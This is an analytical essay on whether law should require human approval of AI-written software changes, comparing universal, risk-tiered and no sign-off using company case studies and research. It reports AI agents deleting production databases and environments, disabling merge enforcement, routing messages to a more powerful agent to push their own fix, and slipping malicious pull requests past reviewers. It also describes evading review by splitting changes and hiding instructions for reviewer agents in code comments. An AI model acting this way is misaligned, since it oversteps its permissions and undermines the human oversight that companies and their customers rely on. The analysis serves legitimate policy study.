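The two accounts may be compatible. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report, says Amazon's 90-day reset covered about 335 critical systems. The reset would have slowed AI-assisted work on those systems even though it wasn't a rule about AI. Treadwell may also have proposed the sign-off without Amazon ever adopting it. Both explanations are guesses, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* goes too far when it cites Amazon's sign-off rule as an established fact.

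If Amazon's account is accurate, the incident is poor evidence for a sign-off rule, because a person already stood between the AI tool and the live system and made the mistake. Wharton recommends senior review of "AI-suggested" changes as well as AI-assisted ones, which would cover this case. But a law written that way could apply whenever an engineer asked an AI tool a question before making a change.

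### Why supporters want every change covered

A small edit can break authentication, the part of a service that checks who a user is. Suppose a login system lets people in if they enter the right password and a valid one-time code. If an AI agent tidying up that file changes "and" to "or", someone with a stolen password can log in without the code. The service appears to work normally because legitimate users can still log in.

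A rule that exempts low-risk changes depends on someone correctly identifying which changes are low-risk. That person may judge a change by its size or description, and both can mislead. The malicious pull request in AISI's test looked like a minor crash fix. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the production database while working on a staging task, which most schemes would probably class as low-risk. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, agents that moved a function missed other files that referred to it, so a change that looks confined to one file may affect others.

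The people who sort changes by risk may also have reasons to get it wrong, since an engineer facing a deadline benefits from calling a change routine. If an AI system does the sorting, as Claude does when it rates the risk of some project designs at Anthropic, one mistaken rating can also remove the human check. Supporters of universal sign-off would rather have people approve many harmless changes than rely on these judgements.

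This is a serious argument, but a universal rule also requires someone to decide which changes count as AI changes. Manji's records from Bashi AI showed how unreliable those labels can be. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring approval for every change, whoever wrote it, but that would require much more review. Crane, whose company suffered the deletion, asked for confirmation only of destructive operations, and Wharton recommends senior review only for changes that affect critical parts of a business.

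### Would narrower permissions be enough?

Opponents can reply that limiting the agents' access would have prevented several of these failures without an approver. Amazon made this argument about an earlier incident. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let its Kiro coding agent make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool that customers use to track their costs was disrupted for 13 hours. Amazon said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and blamed a misconfigured role. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro prompts for authorization by default.

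| Case | What the agent could reach | A limit that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Everything in the Railway account | A token that could only manage domains |
| AWS cost tool | Whatever the engineer's role allowed | A role that could not delete the environment |
| AISI's test | The open internet, including GitHub | A short list of permitted sites |
| Anthropic's incident agent | Logs, documents and company chat | A block on messages to agents that write code |

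These limits have clear advantages over human approval. They work at any hour, whereas reviewers get tired and an agent can persuade them to make an exception. Companies can also make mistakes reversible. Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, which would have let Crane undo the damage without anyone having to review the command.

Supporters answer that the people who set permissions make mistakes. Crane didn't know what his token could do, and the AWS engineer had more access than anyone expected. Amazon insisted that access controls were to blame, but it also added "mandatory peer review for production access", which The Decoder reports had not been in place before. This suggests that Amazon wanted a second layer of protection. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter, objected that such reviews need the people Amazon had been laying off by the thousands.

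The narrower tokens Railway offered might not have protected PocketOS either. Abdelwahab describes them as limited to one workspace, project or environment, but not to one kind of operation. If Crane's domain token had to work in production, a narrower version might still have been able to delete the production volume.

Anthropic had already followed the advice to limit permissions, but its incident agent was allowed to post messages and used them to reach an agent with more power. Blocking such messages would have closed that route, but a company can only block routes it has thought of. The open-source maintainers in AISI's test had even less control, because they had no say over what AISI's agent could reach and could only decide what to accept.

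Permissions also can't block bad changes while allowing good ones. An agent that maintains login code needs permission to edit it, and the same permission lets it write "or" instead of "and". This is the best reason to require human approval of code changes, but the documented damage at PocketOS and AWS came from agents deleting things directly, which tighter access could have prevented. The case for reviewing every merge would be stronger if supporters could point to comparable damage from flawed AI code that went through the normal release process without human approval.

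## The case against any legal requirement

An engineering argument against a sign-off law is that human review of AI-written code no longer does much good. A policy argument is that companies should decide for themselves when to use human review, whether or not it helps. A person can accept either argument without the other.

### Monperrus's argument

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the engineering argument for replacing mandatory human review completely with agents. Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published the paper in June and believes it is the first to call for this. It is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

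Monperrus begins with the purposes of code review: finding faults, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of changes to its codebase. He argues that agents can serve each of these at lower cost. He cites research at Microsoft suggesting that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep logic errors. A person usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also examine the full files, the tests and the history of every function involved. To pass on knowledge, agents can write explanations and update documentation with each merge. Monperrus concedes that teams would lose some informal conversation and would need mentoring or pair programming to replace it. He gives no separate argument about team awareness. This is a gap, because a team that stops reading its own changes may discover during an outage that nobody understands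 the system.

Some of his evidence is indirect. He reports that the best agents solve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. But someone has already described those problems, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would notice them itself. Anthropic's experience with its own review tool is more relevant. InfoQ (2026) reported that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests that people had been overlooking a lot. However, the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool, and don't include the faults the tool missed. Anthropic also said at the time that the tool was meant to support human reviewers, and the tool did not approve changes itself.

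Monperrus argues that having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right and pass the tests but contain a subtle error. The reviewer approves them because checking properly would take too long. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* likewise says that developers at the company's customers are "stretched thin" and often skim pull requests.

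Finally, Monperrus argues that for routine changes, the costs of human review already exceed the benefits. Developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. As agents catch more faults, a human reviewer adds less but costs the same. His conclusion depends on how many faults people catch that agents miss, which he doesn't estimate.

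Even so, Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. He therefore argues against universal sign-off, and someone who agreed with him entirely could still support a law limited to high-risk changes.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company where human review declined without any change in the law. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

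Developers started using AI tools at different times, so the researchers compared each person's output before and after they started. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that altered everyone's output at once, such as pressure from the new target. The method can't remove every difference, because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

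Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. The study's main estimate of the rise associated with AI is smaller, at 1.46-fold. Developers don't seem to have produced the increase by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The number of people reviewing code did not keep up. The company's total volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The company responded mostly by automating:

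| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The share of pull requests that humans approved without comment stayed at about half, which partly supports Monperrus's prediction that review would become a formality. But He and colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than the same developer's other pull requests, after allowing for size and month. So AI authorship probably did not make reviewers less careful, but they did have more code of every kind to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations, found that human comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull requests, with or without signs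 of AI use.

Opponents of a law can point out that nothing obviously broke. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes decreased slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

None of this shows that the quality of review held up. A lenient reviewer merges more, so the merge rate could stay steady even if review got weaker. A reversal happens only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for months. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage and had no data on outages.

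The number of problems can also rise while the rate stays steady. If 2% of changes cause trouble, a company that doubles its changes has twice as much trouble. Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, reports roughly this in *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. Its merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and its incidents grew roughly in proportion. Honeycomb may reasonably accept more incidents in exchange for faster development, but they affect its customers too.

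### How many reviewers would it take?

Anthropic says on its engineering page that its merges per day "grew more than tenfold". @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, an article on a Japanese technology site, gives the totals from the company's post of 13 October 2026: an average of about 2,500 a day in May and more than 30,000 in September. GitLab sells tools for managing code and benefits from the idea that older ones can't cope, but its *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) attributes the same totals to Anthropic. The totals count merges into Anthropic's main codebase, not releases to customers.

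If each review took ten minutes, reviewing 30,000 changes a day would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight-hour days. If only one change in ten needed human review, 63 people could do it, not many more than Anthropic would have needed to review every change in May.

| Case | Changes a day | Hours a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in May, every change | 2,500 | 417 | 52 |
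| Anthropic in September, every change | 30,000 | 5,000 | 625 |
| Anthropic in September, one change in ten | 3,000 | 500 | 63 |
| Honeycomb on a peak weekday, every change | 74 | 12 | 1.5 |

The ten minutes per merge is an assumption. At two minutes, 125 people could approve everything Anthropic merged in September, while at half an hour the company would need 1,875. Requiring sign-off at deployment would reduce the number of approvals but not the amount of code to read. At Bashi AI, an approver would have had to review about 150 merges per release.

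Anthropic is also an extreme case. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewing each pull request for ten minutes would take each developer a little over seven hours a month. This is less than 5% of working time, well below the 10 to 15% that Monperrus gives for review at large organizations. The company still let human review decline, perhaps because a proper review takes much longer than ten minutes, or because its developers preferred to use the time to write more code.

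Even Anthropic has managed to have people approve every change on a smaller scale. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in August in which Claude wrote the changes and engineers approved them all. The team reported no customer-facing incidents or rollbacks. If each approval took ten minutes, the work would have occupied about six people full-time. The team also put risky changes behind switches that could turn them off, and tried the riskiest on employees first, so it's unclear how much the approvals contributed to the good result.

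The arithmetic is therefore a strong objection to universal sign-off at a company like Anthropic, but a weak one at most other companies today. It could quickly become a stronger objection there if their output grows as Anthropic's did.

### Slowing down instead

A shortage of reviewers could also be a reason to make fewer changes. If a company's staff can properly review 3,000 changes a day, a sign-off law would in effect limit it to 3,000, and the company would have to choose the most useful ones.

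Monperrus would reply that mandatory review slows AI coding without preserving the quality of human review, because reviewers rush as the queue grows. This argument assumes that agents keep producing at full speed. A company could cap the number of pull requests its agents open, which would keep the queue short and give reviewers time to read each one. Monperrus doesn't consider that option, though he would presumably object to the lost output.

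A company's loss would depend on the value of the changes it didn't make. He et al. found that the extra pull requests at their company included proportionally more features and bug fixes, which suggests real work, but they say their checks don't show what the added code was worth. A company would lose little from a cap that mostly removed marginal features, but a cap that delayed security fixes could be dangerous.

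### When AI reviewers share AI authors' mistakes

Another problem with replacing human reviewers with AI is that an AI reviewer may miss the kinds of mistakes an AI author tends to make, especially if the same model does both jobs.

Suppose an agent's code contains 100 faults and an AI reviewer catches 90 of them. A second, equally good reviewer whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's would catch nine of the remaining ten. But a second copy of the same model might miss all ten. In that case, a person who caught three of them would be more useful than the second copy, even if that person would catch far fewer of the full 100.

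Monperrus acknowledges this risk. He proposes using several agents, possibly with different models and instructions, and merging a change only if they agree. He would also train reviewing agents to admit uncertainty, and have models that specialize in security approve security-sensitive changes.

These steps are sensible, but Monperrus doesn't measure how well they work. Models from different companies probably share fewer blind spots than copies of one model, though some overlap is likely because they have learned from much of the same public code. Using more reviewers also costs more, and if every agent can block a change, each one's false alarms cause delay.

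Monperrus also acknowledges that an attacker could hide an instruction in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to ignore a vulnerability. He says that no one has fully solved this problem and that human reviewers don't have it. Using several models would help only if at least one of them ignored the hidden instruction.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice that relied on AI reviewers. A woman with no formal training in software engineering had agents build a platform for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. Claude wrote the code, and separate Claude agents reviewed it without seeing the conversation in which it was written. Ferris and Bonilla note that shared blind spots were possible but didn't test for them.

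The failures they did find were in the automated checks. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. One report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate. In the worst failure, a monitor misclassified long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

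The operator tried changes in a private test copy and approved each release before it went live, though she could not have reviewed the code line by line. This worked better for pages she could see and use than for backups, which she could judge only from the software's own reports. The study covers one person and one platform, so it can't show whether her approval prevented harm. It does suggest that if several automated reviewers replace a human one, someone still has to check that they work.

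### Leaving the choice to companies

Monperrus makes no proposal about legislation, and Congress hasn't had to debate a general sign-off rule. The nearest objection is probably Senator Rand Paul's worry that the emergency shutoff bill is too broad. That worry applies even more to a sign-off rule, since production code includes everything from a bank's payment system to a restaurant's booking page.

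Opponents could also argue that software development is changing too fast for a statute to keep up. GitHub handled about a billion commits, or saved sets of code changes, in 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A law that specified one method of review could soon require work that no longer made sense.

Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes Anthropic as saying that seven people built its new system for storing and tracking code and moved the company onto it in five months. @IT reports that these engineers now review the intention behind each change and no longer read every line. A law that required line-by-line reading would have forced them back to the old method. Human judgement was still useful, because they often had to stop Claude when it broke a basic design constraint or made something needlessly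 complicated. A more flexible law could allow that kind of review.

Companies can adjust their own rules more easily. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how deeply, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A company could do all of this without a statute and revise it every few months. But a company under pressure to ship can also drop the targets just as quickly.

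Existing liability is another reason not to require sign-off by law. A company whose faulty update harms its customers may already face contract claims, lawsuits or action by its industry's regulator, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. This risk gives the company a reason to pay for human review where review prevents expensive failures. The incentive is weaker if its contracts limit what customers can recover, or if the losses fall on people who have no contract with it, such as the drivers in the PocketOS case.

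The burden on small organizations may be the best practical argument against a universal law. Sole developers would have to find an outside approver, and if the law had required a certified approver, the healthcare operator would have had to hire one. Open-source projects depend heavily on volunteers, and Monperrus notes that contributions can wait weeks for review and that projects die when their maintainers run out of time. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests it classed as joint work by people and AI had received no outside review or comment. Requiring independent approval for each such pull request would create a lot of unpaid work, although much open-source code never runs a live service and might fall outside the rule.

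Lawmakers could exempt small organizations, but size is a poor guide to the harm a failure can cause. Such an exemption would probably have covered both the healthcare practice and PocketOS.

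## The case for requiring sign-off only on high-risk changes

Lawmakers could exempt changes that are unlikely to do much harm, rather than exempting small organizations. Under risk-tiered approval, a person would have to approve a change to a bank's payment system or the deletion of a car-rental company's bookings, but either business could let software approve a new page layout.

Supporters argue that reviewers' attention is scarce and that the law should direct it to the changes where it matters most. Suppose Anthropic had 125 full-time reviewers for the 30,000 changes it merged each day in September. They would have two minutes for each change, which is rarely enough to read a modest one properly. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth would give them twenty minutes per change, which is often enough.

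A change would count as high-risk if it could seriously harm people who rely on the service, if the company couldn't easily reverse it, or if it could weaken other controls. Switching off a security test, for example, harms nobody by itself and takes seconds to undo, but it would count because it can let a dangerous change through while the test is off.

Some people on opposite sides of the debate already hold something close to this view, including Monperrus and Crane, the founder of PocketOS.

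### What financial regulators recommend

Financial regulators have endorsed the principle, mostly in non-binding guidance. On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published 12 practices for using AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes them as a voluntary framework that firms can adapt to their size and risks.

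The final version asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also calls for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses. Infocom, a Greek technology news site, reports that how much oversight a system needs should also depend on how autonomous and complex it is and how well people can explain its results. But each firm chooses its own triggers, so a bank could technically follow the guidance while requiring very few approvals.

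The Financial Stability Board's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), gives examples of when to require approval, including high-risk actions, steps outside an agent's original scope, and payments above a certain value. The draft also tells firms to investigate staff who approve everything an agent recommends.

The FSB's examples of human oversight mostly concern payments, insurance claims and customer service. It discusses software changes under cyber security, where it recommends code review and prompt patching. It also suggests that firms consider using agents to automate some software updates, which would be difficult if every change required human sign-off.

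Singapore has also relied on guidance. Its government published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks, are not legally binding either, though MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when assessing its risk. Neither document legally requires human approval of software changes.

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that many regulatory texts, including the Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2018 principles and the EU's AI Act, call for oversight in proportion to risk but don't specify how to apply it to software development. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy is stricter. Kang says it requires human participation or oversight when banks use AI for "strategic functions", such as approving loans, account openings and transfers.

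That requirement concerns AI that helps make those decisions. Kang extends it to AI that writes the software behind them, arguing that the bank is responsible for the software whoever wrote it. The extension is sensible, but no regulator has confirmed it.

### Kang's graduated scheme

Kang, who works for the cloud company DoiT International, proposes sorting each coding task before an agent starts it. The criteria are whether the task affects a strategic function, how directly it affects customers, whether the company could reverse it without harming customers, and whether it involves personal data.

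| Tier | Tasks covered | What a person does | Kang's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strategic functions | Approves the plan before the agent writes code, then authorizes the release | Lowering a loan threshold |
| 2 | Other tasks that affect customers directly, or indirectly if they involve personal data or are irreversible | Approves the release | Adding a date filter to a mobile banking app |
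| 3 | Most internal tasks | Steps in if monitoring finds a problem | Adding retry logic to an internal build tool |

An internal task moves to a higher tier if it is connected to a strategic function or if the classifier has low confidence in its answers. The company records every classification, test and release, and in the upper tiers it also records who gave approval.

Kang estimates how much the scheme would slow a company but offers no evidence that it prevents harm. In the central estimate, a company keeps 91% of the speed it would have without oversight. This assumes that 70% of tasks are in Tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% are in Tier 2 at 85%, and 10% are in Tier 1 at 55%. Kang had no data from a company using the scheme. If only 40% of tasks were in Tier 3 and the rest were split evenly between the other tiers, the company would keep 81% of its speed, assuming the same speed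 for each tier.

Kang estimates that companies would keep 91% of their speed under tiered rules, compared with 45 to 65% under a uniform rule. The lower range assumes that every task gets the demanding Tier 1 treatment, but a universal sign-off law could require only approval at release, as in Tier 2. On Kang's central figures, companies would then keep 85% of their speed, so tiering would gain them only six percentage points. The model doesn't include review queues, so the gain could be much larger at a company with a long one.

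The published rules can also give a riskier task less oversight, which Kang claims never happens. Suppose the classifier is unsure whether a task affects loans. If the task is internal, the uncertainty sends it to Tier 1. If it directly affects customers, an earlier rule sends it to Tier 2 before the uncertainty is checked. Kang could fix this by putting the uncertainty check first, but the mistake shows how easily a classification scheme can fail to do what its designer intended.

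### How Anthropic does it

Anthropic already requires human review only for regulated or critical code. For other code, Clinton says, several AI reviewers examine each pull request, each looking for a narrow range of problems.

A new AI reviewer starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where it can post comments but a person must approve them. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past it. Once people trust the reviewer enough, its approvals can count, though Anthropic logs them and people check a sample.

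This is the most developed example of tiering in practice, but Clinton doesn't give the criteria for each tier, the size of the sample, or how often people disagree with the automated approvals. He estimates that the current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. That is a useful improvement, but the reviews would still have missed about two-thirds of those bugs.

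### Five changes, classified

Suppose an AI agent at a small online bank proposes the five changes below, and the law has only two tiers. Software may approve low-risk changes, but a person must approve high-risk ones before they take effect. The last column gives the result under Kang's rules as published, if the classifier is confident and the bank hasn't listed the function as strategic.

| Change | Tier | Reason | Result under Kang's rules |
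|---|---|---|---|
| New background colour on a help page | Low | Little harm, and easy to reverse | A person approves the release, because customers use the page |
| Update to an outside library | High, until the bank knows what the library can reach | New code from outsiders may run with access to customer data | Depends on what uses the library |
| Edit to the login check | High | A mistake could let intruders into accounts | A person approves the release |
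| Deletion of a database | High | Rolling back the software won't restore the records | Automatic if the database is internal and nothing strategic depends on it |
| Edit to the approval rules | High | Later changes could avoid review | Automatic if nothing strategic depends on the rules |

The colour change carries some risk, since white text on a white background could hide a notice about fees. But an automated check could catch that, and the bank could restore the old colour in minutes. Kang's rules still require a person to approve the change, which is the kind of work a risk-tiered law is supposed to avoid.

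The library update is the hardest to classify. A library is a package of code that outsiders usually maintain, and Clinton lists poisoned packages among the main threats Anthropic plans for. Even a library that only formats dates normally runs with the same access as the program that uses it, so doing a simple job doesn't make it low-risk. The bank could reasonably put the update in the low tier if that program can't reach customer data or payments. Library updates often contain security fixes, so the scheme would also need a faster route for emergencies.

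The database deletion exposes a gap in Kang's rules. Under them, reversibility matters only when a task affects customers indirectly, so an agent could permanently delete an internal database of staff records without anyone's approval. An agent might well try something similar. DIGIT cites a case study from the FSB's report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Requiring human approval for every irreversible action would close the gap.

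A law that required sign-off only on changes that are hard to reverse would miss the edit to the approval rules. When Bashi AI's agents briefly turned off enforcement for a merge, the settings returned to what they were, but the merged code stayed in the codebase. The law therefore also needs to cover changes that weaken controls, even if they are easy to reverse and don't directly affect customers.

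### Who decides which changes are high-risk

Risk-tiered approval depends on classifying changes correctly. A regulator can write the criteria, but it can't sort thousands of changes a day, so companies will use software for most of the sorting. Each company will usually choose its own software and set the thresholds, even though it benefits when fewer changes need approval.

A classifier can be wrong because it judges the task rather than the agent's actions. Kang's scheme moves a task up a tier if its scope expands, but at PocketOS a single command expanded the scope of a routine task. The company would have needed a second check at the moment of deletion, whatever the task's tier.

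A classification can also become outdated. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' actions and capabilities "can also change over time", especially when they receive new tools or prompts. Kang would raise a task's tier after events such as a security incident or a change in regulation, but doesn't list a model upgrade. The omission is surprising because the Anthropic agent that tried to push its own fix did so after a model upgrade.

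Kang's test for moving a type of task to a lower tier is also too easy to pass. It requires at least 20 consecutive releases without a problem, a rejection rate below 5%, and approval from compliance staff. If 5% of releases caused problems, there would still be a 36% chance of 20 clean ones in a row. Careless reviewing could also help a type of task meet the limit on rejections, because someone who approves everything has a rejection rate of zero. Kang separately proposes tracking how long reviewers take and how often they modify changes, which might expose careless reviewing.

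Splitting a large change into small ones can defeat a rule that applies to each pull request separately. If the law required approval for changes of more than 500 lines, an agent could replace 2,000 lines of login code in ten pull requests of 200 lines each and never need approval. This could happen without any intent to evade the law, because engineers often prefer small pull requests, which are easier to read and reverse. Kang's scheme helps because it classifies the task before the agent writes any code, but someone who wanted to avoid approval could split the task as well.

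A company could instead compare the current code with the last version a person approved, and require approval when the accumulated difference is high-risk. It would have to do this separately for each part of the service. Bashi AI put about 150 merges into each release, so if one merge in ten were high-risk, almost every release would contain at least one and need a person's approval.

Changes that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. Suppose one change adds customers' addresses to the bank's internal log so engineers can trace bank cards that went missing in the post. A month later, another change lets outside contractors read the log to find out why some pages are slow. Together, the changes let contractors see customers' addresses, which they don't need. Kang's rules could put both changes in Tier 3 because they are internal.

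Tests of the whole service can catch some of these combinations. Anthropic tests for conditions that must always hold, such as one user never being able to read another's data, and the results can trigger a manual review. It is also introducing continuous AI scans of its test environment, partly to find faults that appear when two services make incompatible assumptions. But such tests cover only the problems someone anticipated. The bank could pass a test checking that customers can't read each other's data while its contractors can read everyone's addresses.

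### Protected paths, a cautious default and audits

The simplest remedy is a fixed list of protected paths, which are files and folders where every AI change needs a person's approval. The bank's list might include its login code, payment code and approval settings. Software can enforce the list without judging how risky a change is, and an agent would not avoid the approval requirement by describing a change reassuringly or splitting it into small pull requests.

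Changes to the list must also require sign-off, or an agent could remove an entry and then make the change it covered. Moving code out of a protected folder should require sign-off for the same reason. The list has to cover files and dangerous commands, including the kind that deleted PocketOS's database.

A law could set a minimum list of protected paths and let companies add to it. This would address much of the concern about companies classifying their own changes, at least for the most sensitive systems. But changes outside those paths can still affect the same systems. For example, an agent could leave the login code untouched and create a new account page that never calls the login check.

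A second safeguard is to send uncertain cases to the higher tier, as Kang intends. This works only if the classifier flags the cases it is likely to get wrong, and Kang acknowledges that confident mistakes would get through. The safeguard would also triple the reviewers' work if a tenth of changes are high-risk and the classifier marks another fifth as uncertain. At Anthropic's September volume and ten minutes a review, that would take 188 reviewers instead of 63. A company facing that cost would be tempted to adjust its classifier to mark fewer changes as uncertain.

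Audits of the low tier can show whether a company has sorted its changes correctly. Suppose Anthropic puts 27,000 changes a day in the low tier and people review a random 1% of them. At ten minutes each, the reviews would occupy about six people. If one in a thousand of those changes belonged in the high tier, the company would misclassify 27 a day and the auditors would find about one every four days. Sampling riskier code more heavily, as Anthropic does, should find mistakes faster, but the company would still need some random checks in the areas it considers safe.

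Audits can therefore show that a classifier is unreliable, but they won't stop most individual mistakes. When auditors find a mistake, the company should search for similar changes that are already live and move that whole category to the higher tier until it has fixed the classifier. The auditors should also be independent of the people who set the thresholds. The Financial Stability Board similarly recommended in its June draft that staff who monitor an AI system after its release should not have helped to design it.

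## Whether human approval catches harmful changes

A sign-off rule prevents harm only if the reviewer can recognize a bad change and is willing to reject it. Reviewers sometimes do both, as the open-source maintainer did in AISI's test. How often they do so is much less certain, and most recent figures come from companies that have stopped requiring human approval for some changes.

### Vercel's experiment

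In 2026 Vercel let software approve low-risk changes to its largest codebase, which holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. Engineers open more than 400 pull requests there each week. Previously, a person had to approve every one, and the average wait for a merge was 29 hours. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, people had approved more than half without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. The Vercel team described earlier still requires a person to approve every merge.

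Vercel used Google's Gemini model to read each pull request and label it high-risk or low-risk. The model was meant to label changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure as high-risk, and changes to styling, tests, documentation or switched-off features as low-risk. It had to quote lines from the change before giving its label, so that a reassuring title wouldn't determine the label. Regardless of the model's label, any pull request touching 100 or more files counted as high-risk, and changes to protected paths needed human review.

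Vercel introduced the system in three phases. At first the classifier labelled changes without affecting them, and staff spent about three weeks correcting its instructions. The classifier then posted its label and reasons on each pull request, where engineers could dispute them. In the last phase, Vercel's agent approved low-risk changes automatically, while a person still had to approve high-risk ones. Vercel had decided beforehand to stop if the share of changes that engineers later undid tripled from its usual 1.7%, if rollbacks tripled, or if the team turned against the system.

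Engineers merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none. People reviewed another 513 low-risk changes, and engineers reverted two of those. Rollbacks fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9. Only one rollback involved an incident, which was caused by a change to the site's redirects that the classifier had labelled high-risk and a person had reviewed and approved.

The wait for a first review of a large high-risk change also fell, from 24.7 hours to 9, as each reviewer's load dropped from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This is encouraging for risk-tiered approval, though the classifier's warnings may have prompted some of the concerns. Reviewers still rubber-stamped 11.9% of high-risk changes, down from 12.4%, so a lighter workload apparently did little to reduce careless approval.

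### What Vercel's figures can't show

Vercel's evidence doesn't establish its conclusion that mandatory review "was already theater", mainly because engineers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed. They had more reason to request review when a change worried them, so the reviewed changes may already have been riskier. Review could have prevented several reverts among those changes and still left more reverts than in the unreviewed group.

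Two reverts are also too few to support a comparison. If review made no difference, both reverts among the 1,184 changes would still fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting that review halves the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.2%, Vercel would need roughly 12,000 changes in each group, more than a year of pull requests for this codebase.

As in He and colleagues' study, counting reverts leaves out unnoticed flaws. The classifier labelled 92% of security changes high-risk. It labelled the other 8% low-risk, so they could go live without a person reading them unless they touched a protected path. The classifier also labelled changes low-risk when it found no evidence of risk. That is the reverse of Kang's rule for uncertain cases, although Vercel says it tuned the system to err towards high-risk.

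The approvals without comment are also ambiguous, because a reviewer who carefully reads a correct one-line styling fix may have nothing to say about it, and so leave the same record as one who never read it. Vercel also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells the agent that approved the changes and the service that passed them to Gemini.

### Results from Intercom, Anthropic and Meta

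At Intercom, several AI agents each check one aspect of a pull request, such as its logic or whether it matches its description. The system does not approve large changes. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports a pilot of just over 100 changes with no reverts, so the true revert rate could still be as high as about 3%. In the next four weeks, 497 changes written by Claude went live with no human reviewer.

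Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. Agents now drive more than 93% of the company's pull requests, so the changes that people still write may be unusually difficult. The 35% fall in downtime is also hard to attribute to automated approval, because it happened during a company-wide effort to double productivity. That goal also gave Intercom a reason to present the faster process as safe.

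According to Intercom, people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused a past outage. This is weak evidence against human review, because when a company requires approval for every change, any harmful change that gets through will have been approved. The count also leaves out the harmful changes that reviewers stopped. More importantly, Intercom admits that most of its largest outages came from infrastructure, unexpected customer behaviour or outside suppliers rather than product code. A rule about approving code would have done little to prevent many of them.

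The same selection problem affects Clinton's estimate that Anthropic's automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Those bugs had all got past the checks in use at the time, so the estimate suggests that automated review can add to human review, but not that it would catch the bugs people were already stopping. Anthropic, which sells automated review, also made the estimate in hindsight.

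An example from Anthropic should worry supporters of sign-off. Its tool flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone. Overall, the tool reported problems in 84% of pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50, so a small change couldn't be assumed safe.

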